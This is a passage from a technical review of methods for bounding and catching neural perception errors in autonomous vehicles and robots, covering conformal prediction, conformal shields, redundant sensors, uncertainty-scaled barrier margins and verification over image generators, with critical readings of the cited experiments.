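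An overestimate of 0.18 is far too large for a safety argument that depends on a δ of 0.0001. The researchers measured calibration in ten bins, each 0.1 wide, so their results cannot distinguish a confidence of 0.91 from one of 0.9999. They suggest using such a monitor as an early warning and not as the final check on safety, which seems right. Neither vehicle had a network that processes images, so the experiments do not test how the approach handles confident perception errors.

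### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one. It makes no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

Suppose an engineer has measured the network's error on 19 test images and wants an upper bound that will hold for a new image with 90% probability. The engineer sorts the 19 errors and takes the 18th smallest as the bound. If the new image comes from the same source as the test images, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th among all 20 errors. It exceeds the bound only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 10%.

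In general, with *N* calibration errors and an allowed failure probability α, the bound is

η = the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest calibration error

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new error is then at most η with probability at least 1 − α. The one condition is that the old and new errors are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent samples from one source satisfy this, but successive frames of a video generally do not.

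A small α still requires a lot of data. For α = 0.0001, the method needs at least 9,999 calibration errors to give a finite bound. With exactly 9,999, the bound is the largest of them. A new error exceeds it with a probability of 1 in 10,000, but this is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. By the rule of three, the true rate at which new errors exceed the bound is above 3 in 10,000 for about one set in twenty.

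Conformal prediction counts silent errors but does not show which outputs are wrong while the vehicle is driving. If the network sometimes mistakes a side strip for the centre line and is off by 3 m, those errors enter the sorted list as 3 m, however familiar their activation patterns look. If they make up more than a share α of the outputs, they will usually raise the bound to 3 m. If they are rarer, the bound may be much smaller, and the guarantee allows them as exceptions.

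The guarantee covers all outputs, not specifically those that a monitor accepts. Suppose 5% of all outputs have errors above the bound and the monitor rejects half of all outputs. If it accepted all the outputs with large errors, 10% of the accepted outputs would have errors above the bound. For separate images, the engineer can avoid this by finalizing the monitor first and then calibrating only on the outputs it accepts. On a moving vehicle, a rejection also triggers the fallback, which changes the images the camera records next, so the monitor and the fallback need to be running during the calibration drives.

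### Error bounds for whole runs

A proof about a whole run needs an error bound that holds at every step. One could calculate a separate conformal bound for each of the *T* steps and combine them with the union bound, but if the allowed failure probability for the run is α, each step gets only α/*T*. For an hour-long run at ten frames a second with α = 5%, this would require about 720,000 recorded drives.

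Waite and colleagues divide the possible states into a few regions instead, because a network's error often depends more on where the vehicle is than on how long it has been driving:

1. Record many complete runs with the controller that the vehicle will use.
2. For each run, note the largest error in each region.
3. Use these numbers to calculate a conformal bound for each of the *M* regions, with a failure probability of α/*M*.
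4. Calculate every state the vehicle could reach if the error in each region stays within that region's bound.

By the union bound, all the errors in a new run stay within their bounds with probability at least 1 − α, so the vehicle stays within the calculated states with at least that probability. Each run contributes only one number per region, so the frames within a run can depend on one another in any way, and a burst of 50 bad frames in one region counts once.

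The researchers tested this on the mountain car, using a network that estimates the car's position from an image. They recorded 4,000 runs of up to 90 steps, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With a single bound for all states, the calculated range of possible positions reached a maximum width of 0.939, more than half of the 1.8-unit track. Seven optimised regions reduced this to 0.115, compared with 0.225 for an earlier method that varies the bound with time. In the later paper by Geng and colleagues, the time-based method reached 0.177 with more tuning data, so the regions' advantage was smaller than it first appeared.

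In the later paper, the errors stayed within the seven-region bounds in 95.2% of the test runs, close to the intended 95%. The other 4.8%, about 96 of the 2,000 runs, contained at least one error outside the bounds. The guarantee allows for these runs, and an error outside the bounds does not necessarily cause a failure.

Geng and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to take a corner. Using nine regions, they showed that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls with 95% confidence. In tests, 97.5% of runs stayed within the error bounds.

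The corner takes five seconds, and an hour contains 720 such periods. If each had the same guarantee, errors could exceed their bounds in 36 of them. The engineers would need about 648,000 calibration runs, rather than the study's 1,000, to limit the chance of any such error to 1% per hour with nine equally weighted regions.

These guarantees hold for new runs that resemble the calibration runs, with the same range of starting states, the same controller and the same sensor conditions. The calibration runs don't have to resemble the network's training data. Waite and colleagues trained their network on images with varying contrast but no blur, then blurred the images in both the calibration and test runs. The bounds were valid because the calibration data included the errors that blur causes. If they had calibrated on sharp images and tested on blurred ones, the guarantee would not have applied.

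### Conformal shields

A shield is a filter that blocks unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built one for a simulated robot, modelled on TaxiNet, that follows a taxiway's centre line. Their network returns a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. Conformal prediction makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95% or 99%. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If no action meets this condition, the robot is stuck.

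The guarantee about the set applies to new images from the same distribution as the calibration images. The researchers would like a stronger guarantee that any action the shield allows is safe with the same probability, but they have not proved it. The calibration data come from a robot without a shield, and the shield changes which positions the robot reaches and therefore which images it sees. They suggest collecting new data with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but they have not shown that this leads to the stronger guarantee.

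Their theorem about complete runs covers only perfect perception. If every allowed action has a risk of at most λ and the robot never gets stuck, the chance of failure within *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.1, the strictest value in their experiments, this limit is 96% over 30 steps.

In their experiments, the shield generally reduced failures compared with one that relied on the network's single estimate. Part of the reduction came from runs that got stuck before they could fail. Scarbro and Mangal later tested the same kind of shield over 20 steps. At the setting with the fewest failures, 12.5% of the runs failed, 85.5% got stuck and 2% finished safely. At the setting with the most safe finishes, 25% finished safely and nearly all the others failed.

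Scarbro and Mangal propose a shield that does not depend on where the calibration data were collected. It uses a separate range of error rates for each true state, taken from the Clopper–Pearson intervals. A new controller changes how often the aircraft visits each state, but not how often the network misreads that state. The shield uses these ranges and the readings so far to compute which probability distributions over the states are possible. It allows an action only if the action is acceptable with probability at least β under every one of these distributions.

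In their taxiing model, the aircraft is guaranteed to avoid failure for *H* steps with probability at least β^*H*, provided that the true error rates lie within the intervals. With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability is 36%. In simulation, 66% of the runs avoided failure, although some of them got stuck. The guarantee held, but both figures are far too low for an aircraft. Guaranteeing 99% over 20 steps would require a β of 0.9995.

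A change in lighting or weather can still move the error rates outside the intervals. The shield also treats successive readings as independent given the true state, much like the Markov chain models of TaxiNet. If the network misreads the same painted strip five times, the shield counts five independent readings and assigns a higher probability to the wrong position. The simulations also drew each reading independently, so they do not show how the shield would perform against persistent errors.

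## Other ways to catch or tolerate errors on familiar inputs

If a wrong output comes with the same activations as a right one, a monitor that reads only those activations must accept both or reject both. Catching the error requires information from another source. Monitors trained to predict errors use labelled failures, and conformal methods use a record of past errors. Other methods use a second sensor, earlier images, the laws of motion or a model of what the camera can see.

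### A second sensor

Suppose the vehicle in the road example also has a satellite receiver whose position is never off by more than 0.5 m. The camera network's error is also assumed to be at most 0.5 m, so the two positions differ by at most 1 m when both bounds hold, and a larger difference triggers an alarm. If there is no alarm, the camera estimate is within 1 m of the receiver's position and therefore within 1.5 m of the true position, which is the largest error the example's controller can tolerate. The constant 2 m error that took the vehicle past the limit in eight steps would trigger an alarm in the first frame, even if its activation pattern were familiar.

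The safety proof now depends on the receiver's error bound instead of the network's. If no sensor has a guaranteed bound, the argument for redundancy is probabilistic. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of mud on a camera lens in a vehicle that merges camera, radar and lidar data into a single channel. Two independent sensing systems that each fail with probability *p* would both fail with a probability of only *p*².

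Independent errors would also greatly reduce the testing needed, according to formulas in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021). Suppose two networks are allowed to be wrong together at most once in 100 million outputs. Showing this directly, with 95% confidence, takes 300 million test inputs without a joint error. If the errors are independent, it is enough to show that each network is wrong at most once in 10,000 outputs, which takes about 37,000 error-free outputs per network.

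The saving depends on the errors being uncorrelated. For two networks with the same error rate *p* and a correlation ρ between their errors,

P(both wrong) = *p*² + ρ *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.6, both networks are wrong at the same time in about 6 of 100,000 cases, which is 6,000 times the target. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the rate would be about 100 times the target.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors of networks that differed in training data, design and starting weights, on simple image-classification tasks. Training groups of networks to make independent errors could bring the average correlation to zero, but also made them less accurate. The researchers then gave each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, to simulate different sensors. This reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to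 realise the full saving.

### Common-cause failures

A common-cause failure occurs when one condition makes several components fail at once. Heavy rain can degrade both a camera and a lidar, and a parked van can hide a child from both. Software faults can also cause such failures by freezing or delaying sensor data before the vehicle combines it, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The paper also warns that an outside disturbance combined with a worn or shifted sensor can produce what looks like ordinary clutter, which the vehicle may then accept as a real object.

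Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often a camera and a lidar miss the same object. They ran one detector for each sensor on the validation scenes of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. An object counted as found if the detected rectangle overlapped enough with the true one when seen from above. The first three result columns below come from the published shares, and the last is the product of the two miss rates.

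| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

Distance is one reason the camera and lidar miss the same objects, since faraway objects give the camera few pixels and the lidar few points. It doesn't explain everything, because even within each distance band, joint misses are more common than they would be if the two sensors failed independently. Within 10 metres, where a miss is most dangerous, they are nearly twice as common as that. The lidar still finds 72% of the objects that the camera misses there.

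The miss rates are high partly because they include distant objects and objects that a detector found but placed badly. They also depend on the two detectors chosen. But the scenes are ordinary test data, so a familiarity monitor would tend to accept most of these errors.

The two sensors disagreed on 31% of all objects in this experiment, far too many to raise an alarm each time. The vehicle could treat an object as real if either sensor reports it, but it would then also react to the false detections of both, which the table does not include. A simpler second sensor may also lack the necessary detail. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency brake that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot tell the two apart, so a brake that relied on the laser alone would have to stop for everything.

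A different method applied to the same image is a weaker check than a different sensor. Santa Cruz and colleagues tested classical geometric methods, which involve no training, on images of a traffic sign shaped like a triangle with its corners cut off. Four of the methods gave usable answers for 70% to 86% of the camera positions, but each method's worst orientation error among those answers was between 66 and 82 degrees. The sign's outline looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees, so any method that relies on it can make the same mistake about which way up the sign is.

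### Earlier images and the laws of motion

A vehicle can also compare its estimates with those from a moment earlier. The survey *Run-Time Performance Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a method that tracks each detected object from image to image and flags a possible miss if the object suddenly disappears from the detector's output. The method also transfers each object found in one view of a stereo camera to the other view and checks whether the detector found it there too. The survey gives no figures for how many misses these checks catch.

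Tracking predicts where an object should appear, so it can reveal a miss even when the detector returns no rectangle to check. It works only if the detector found the object at least once, and it can raise false alarms when a real object is hidden behind another.

Physical limits provide another check. If a pedestrian's estimated position moves 2 m between images taken a tenth of a second apart, the pedestrian would have to run at 72 km/h, so at least one of the estimates is wrong. If the error grows by only 0.2 m per image, the implied speed is 7 km/h, a normal jogging speed, so this check would miss it.

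Comparing the estimate of the vehicle's own position with the previous estimate and the steering command can reveal a change in the error but not a constant error, as the road example showed.

Comparing different kinds of estimate, such as position and heading, can reveal some constant errors. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second, and the network reports a heading of zero when the true heading is 5 degrees. The aircraft moves sideways at 0.44 metres per second, so after three seconds its position estimate has shifted sideways by 1.3 metres, which contradicts the reported heading. But if the network mistakes a parallel side strip for the centre line, every position estimate is off by the same amount and the heading is still correct. The estimates are then consistent with taxiing along a different line, so no check on motion alone can find the mistake.

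The available evidence on ordinary inputs suggests a modest benefit, since adding three earlier scans improved Yatbaz and colleagues' trained lidar monitor only slightly.

### Margins that grow with uncertainty

ATOM-CBF, which Yun and Azizan introduced in November 2025, replaces a barrier function's fixed error bound with one that depends on an uncertainty score:

1. For each measurement in a calibration set, divide the network's error by the uncertainty score.
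2. Take the largest of these ratios, φ. There is a separate φ for each estimated quantity, here the distance and direction of an obstacle.
3. While the vehicle is moving, multiply each φ by the score of the current measurement and combine the results into one error margin.

A high score makes the safety filter more cautious. The researchers tried two scores, one of which is the disagreement among five separately trained networks. The other, SCOD, needs only one network and compares that network's sensitivity on the new input and on the training data.

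In the first test of ATOM-CBF, a simulated small racing car had to drive around an obstacle. Its lidar network had been trained on circles with a radius of at most half a metre, but the test obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. The car collided in 18% of 1,000 runs with an ordinary filter that had no error margin, and in none with ATOM-CBF. It reached its goal in 96.1% of runs with SCOD but in 33.7% with the five networks, because their very large margins often left it stuck. In a second test, a four-legged robot faced a cube in simulated fog after training on spheres in clear scenes. It collided in 97 of 100 runs with the ordinary filter and in none with ATOM-CBF.

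These are good results for unfamiliar measurements, but the margin does not grow when a wrong measurement looks familiar. On the racing car's calibration scans, the average SCOD score was 4.28 and φ for distance was 0.0369 m per unit of score, so the distance part of the margin was 0.16 m. Scores on the new shapes were about 2.5 times as high, which gives 0.39 m. If the network placed an obstacle 2 m too far away on a scan with an average calibration score, the distance part would still be 0.16 m.

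The calibration step also discards some measurements that could widen the margin. A measurement with a low score and a substantial error produces a very large ratio of error to score, so Yun and Azizan drop all measurements whose scores are far from the average. When they kept everything, φ for distance more than doubled and the share of runs that reached the goal fell to 28.3%. The errors they dropped from this data set may have been harmless. If the scan that doubled φ had an unusually low score, its distance error was only about 6 to 12 cm. A confident error of 2 m in the calibration data would have made φ far larger, and the researchers would have had to either ignore that error or accept a margin so wide that the car got stuck.

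The margin isn't a reliable error bound on unfamiliar scans either. With SCOD, the true distance lay within the margin at only 21% of time steps, even though no run ended in a collision. The researchers present the safety results as empirical and dependent on the score's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. They did not run ATOM-CBF on familiar obstacles, which would have been a useful test because the robot with the ordinary filter collided in 2% of runs where the spheres were familiar and the scenes were clear.

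### Correcting the estimate

In the correction by Miao and colleagues, the controller acts on the riskiest state that could have produced the estimate, whether or not the input looks familiar. If the network often estimates 40 m to the car ahead when the true distance is 25 m, the possible states for a 40 m estimate include 25 m, so the controller allows for the car being that close.

To learn these sets, the researchers drove a simulated car for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and recorded about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. They used the pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, whose random weights make its answer slightly different each time it runs. Running it many times on one estimate produces a set of possible states.

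The safety theorem needs three assumptions:

- The controller would keep the car safe if every estimate were perfect.
- The set always contains the true state.
- A command that keeps the car safe in a riskier state also keeps it safe in a less risky one.

The controller picks a command that is safe in the riskiest state of the set. The true state is in the set and no riskier, so the command is safe there too.

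The third assumption is natural for following distance, because braking that is hard enough at 10 m is also hard enough at 20 m. It is less natural for steering, because a car left of the lane's centre and one equally far to the right carry the same risk but need opposite commands. The researchers adjusted their measure of risk by trial and error to satisfy the assumption.

The correction rescued 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios, but its success depended strongly on the controller. Of the 15 unsafe scenarios for each controller, it rescued 6 with a version of the Pure Pursuit steering method, 12 with a version of the Stanley method and all 15 with a simple kinematic method. The perception networks and the correction were the same each time. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to true states outside the learned set, but the controller evidently affects how often that happens or how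 much harm it does.

All 45 unsafe scenarios occurred in difficult weather, where large errors were common enough to appear in the training record. In clear weather the car was safe even without the correction, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare errors on ordinary images. Such an error is probably missing from the learned set. Adding it by hand would widen the set every time the network gave that estimate, including the many times it was right.

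### Error bounds from the geometry of a known object

The certified estimator that Santa Cruz and colleagues published in January 2026 needs no monitor to decide whether an image is familiar. Its error bound covers every picture of one known flat object taken from a given range of camera positions and angles. The method uses a drawing program, derived from the geometry of the camera and the object, that produces the image for any such pose. The researchers use it to train a network that recovers the pose from the image, then calculate the bound:

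1. Draw the object from every pose on a grid with spacing *s*, and find the network's largest error on these images, *E*.
2. Find *L*_draw, the most an image can change per unit change in pose, and *L*_net, the most the estimate can change per unit change in the image.
3. Find *a*, the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image.

The error at any pose in the range is then at most

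(*a* + *s*)(*L*_draw · *L*_net + 1) + *E*

The formula adds three terms, one for each of these facts: every pose is near a grid pose, the network gives similar answers for the two poses, and its error on the grid is at most *E*.

For the triangular sign, the grid had 1.58 million poses spaced 50 mm and 5 degrees apart. No two poses produced the same image, so the researchers set *a* to zero. The largest position error on the grid was 375 mm, and the certified bound was 434 mm. For a 30-centimetre model of runway markings, the bound was 2.03 m. The camera was 1.2 to 4 m from the model and up to 0.6 m off centre in each direction. A program that ignored the image and always answered with the middle of this region would have a straight-line error of at most 1.64 m, so the runway bound is too loose to be useful. The sign's bound is about half the largest error such a program would make for the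 sign.

The mathematics also has a gap. A black-and-white image changes in jumps, one pixel at a time, so strictly speaking *L*_draw does not exist. The published calculation sets it to 1, but the value matters little here, since setting it to 5 would raise the sign's bound only from 434 to 467 mm.

The researchers checked the bounds on 500,000 synthetic images of each object, and every error was within them. But they took these images from the same grids they had used to find *E*, so the check could not have failed. They also ran the system on 1,320 frames from a real camera in a cluttered room and showed small errors on 12 selected frames.

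The bound assumes that the image shows the known object. A separate detector checks this by comparing the image with drawings of the object from nearby poses, allowing for some wrong pixels. The researchers note that this is reliable only if images of anything else differ from every possible drawing by more than that allowance. A painted strip shaped like a centre line would violate this condition, and the estimator would accurately report the aircraft's position relative to the wrong line.

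### Proofs over a model of the images

A proof can also avoid using an error bound by following images through the real perception network. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) do this in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* for a simulated car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. They replace the camera with a small image generator that takes the car's state and the height of the sun as inputs. The sun can be anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees high, so the generator defines a set of possible images for each state.

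The researchers divide the starting distances (up to 60 m) and speeds (up to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they first simulate thousands of runs to look for a collision. If they find none, they try to prove that there cannot be one:

1. Calculate limits on every image that the generator can produce from the states in the cell.
2. From these, calculate limits on the network's distance estimates, the braking commands and the car's next states.
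3. Repeat for each time step until the car has certainly stopped or might have hit the obstacle.

If the limits are too loose to decide, the procedure splits the cell into smaller ones or works backwards from the collision.

The proof does not assume that the network is accurate, so if the network makes a confident error on a generated image, the calculation includes that error and its effect on the braking. The proof also allows the sun's height to take any value at every step, so it covers errors that persist from image to image. The Markov chain models of TaxiNet do not cover these persistent errors.

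| Image generator | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier greyscale generator, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Earlier greyscale generator, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour generator, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The researchers had not yet analysed the undecided cells in the last row, except for three. Most of the collisions have little to do with perception, because the car can slow down by at most 7.93 m/s² and from about 32% of the starting states would hit the obstacle even if it braked fully from the start.

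More accurate networks can be harder to verify. The researchers replaced the benchmark's original perception network with a smaller one of a simpler type. The original had an average distance error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the replacement. But in ten GPU-hours, the procedure proved only 10 cells safe with the original and 120 with the replacement.

Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the generated images and that no formal result connects those images to a real camera's. They trained the colour generator on 150 simulated drives in one virtual town, and its images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The images scored 0.82 on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical, when compared with simulated images from drives held out of training. Only the sun's height varies, so the proof does not cover rain, a dirty lens or an unusual road marking. A silent error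 can still occur on a real image that the generator cannot produce, even if the network's activations on that image look ordinary.
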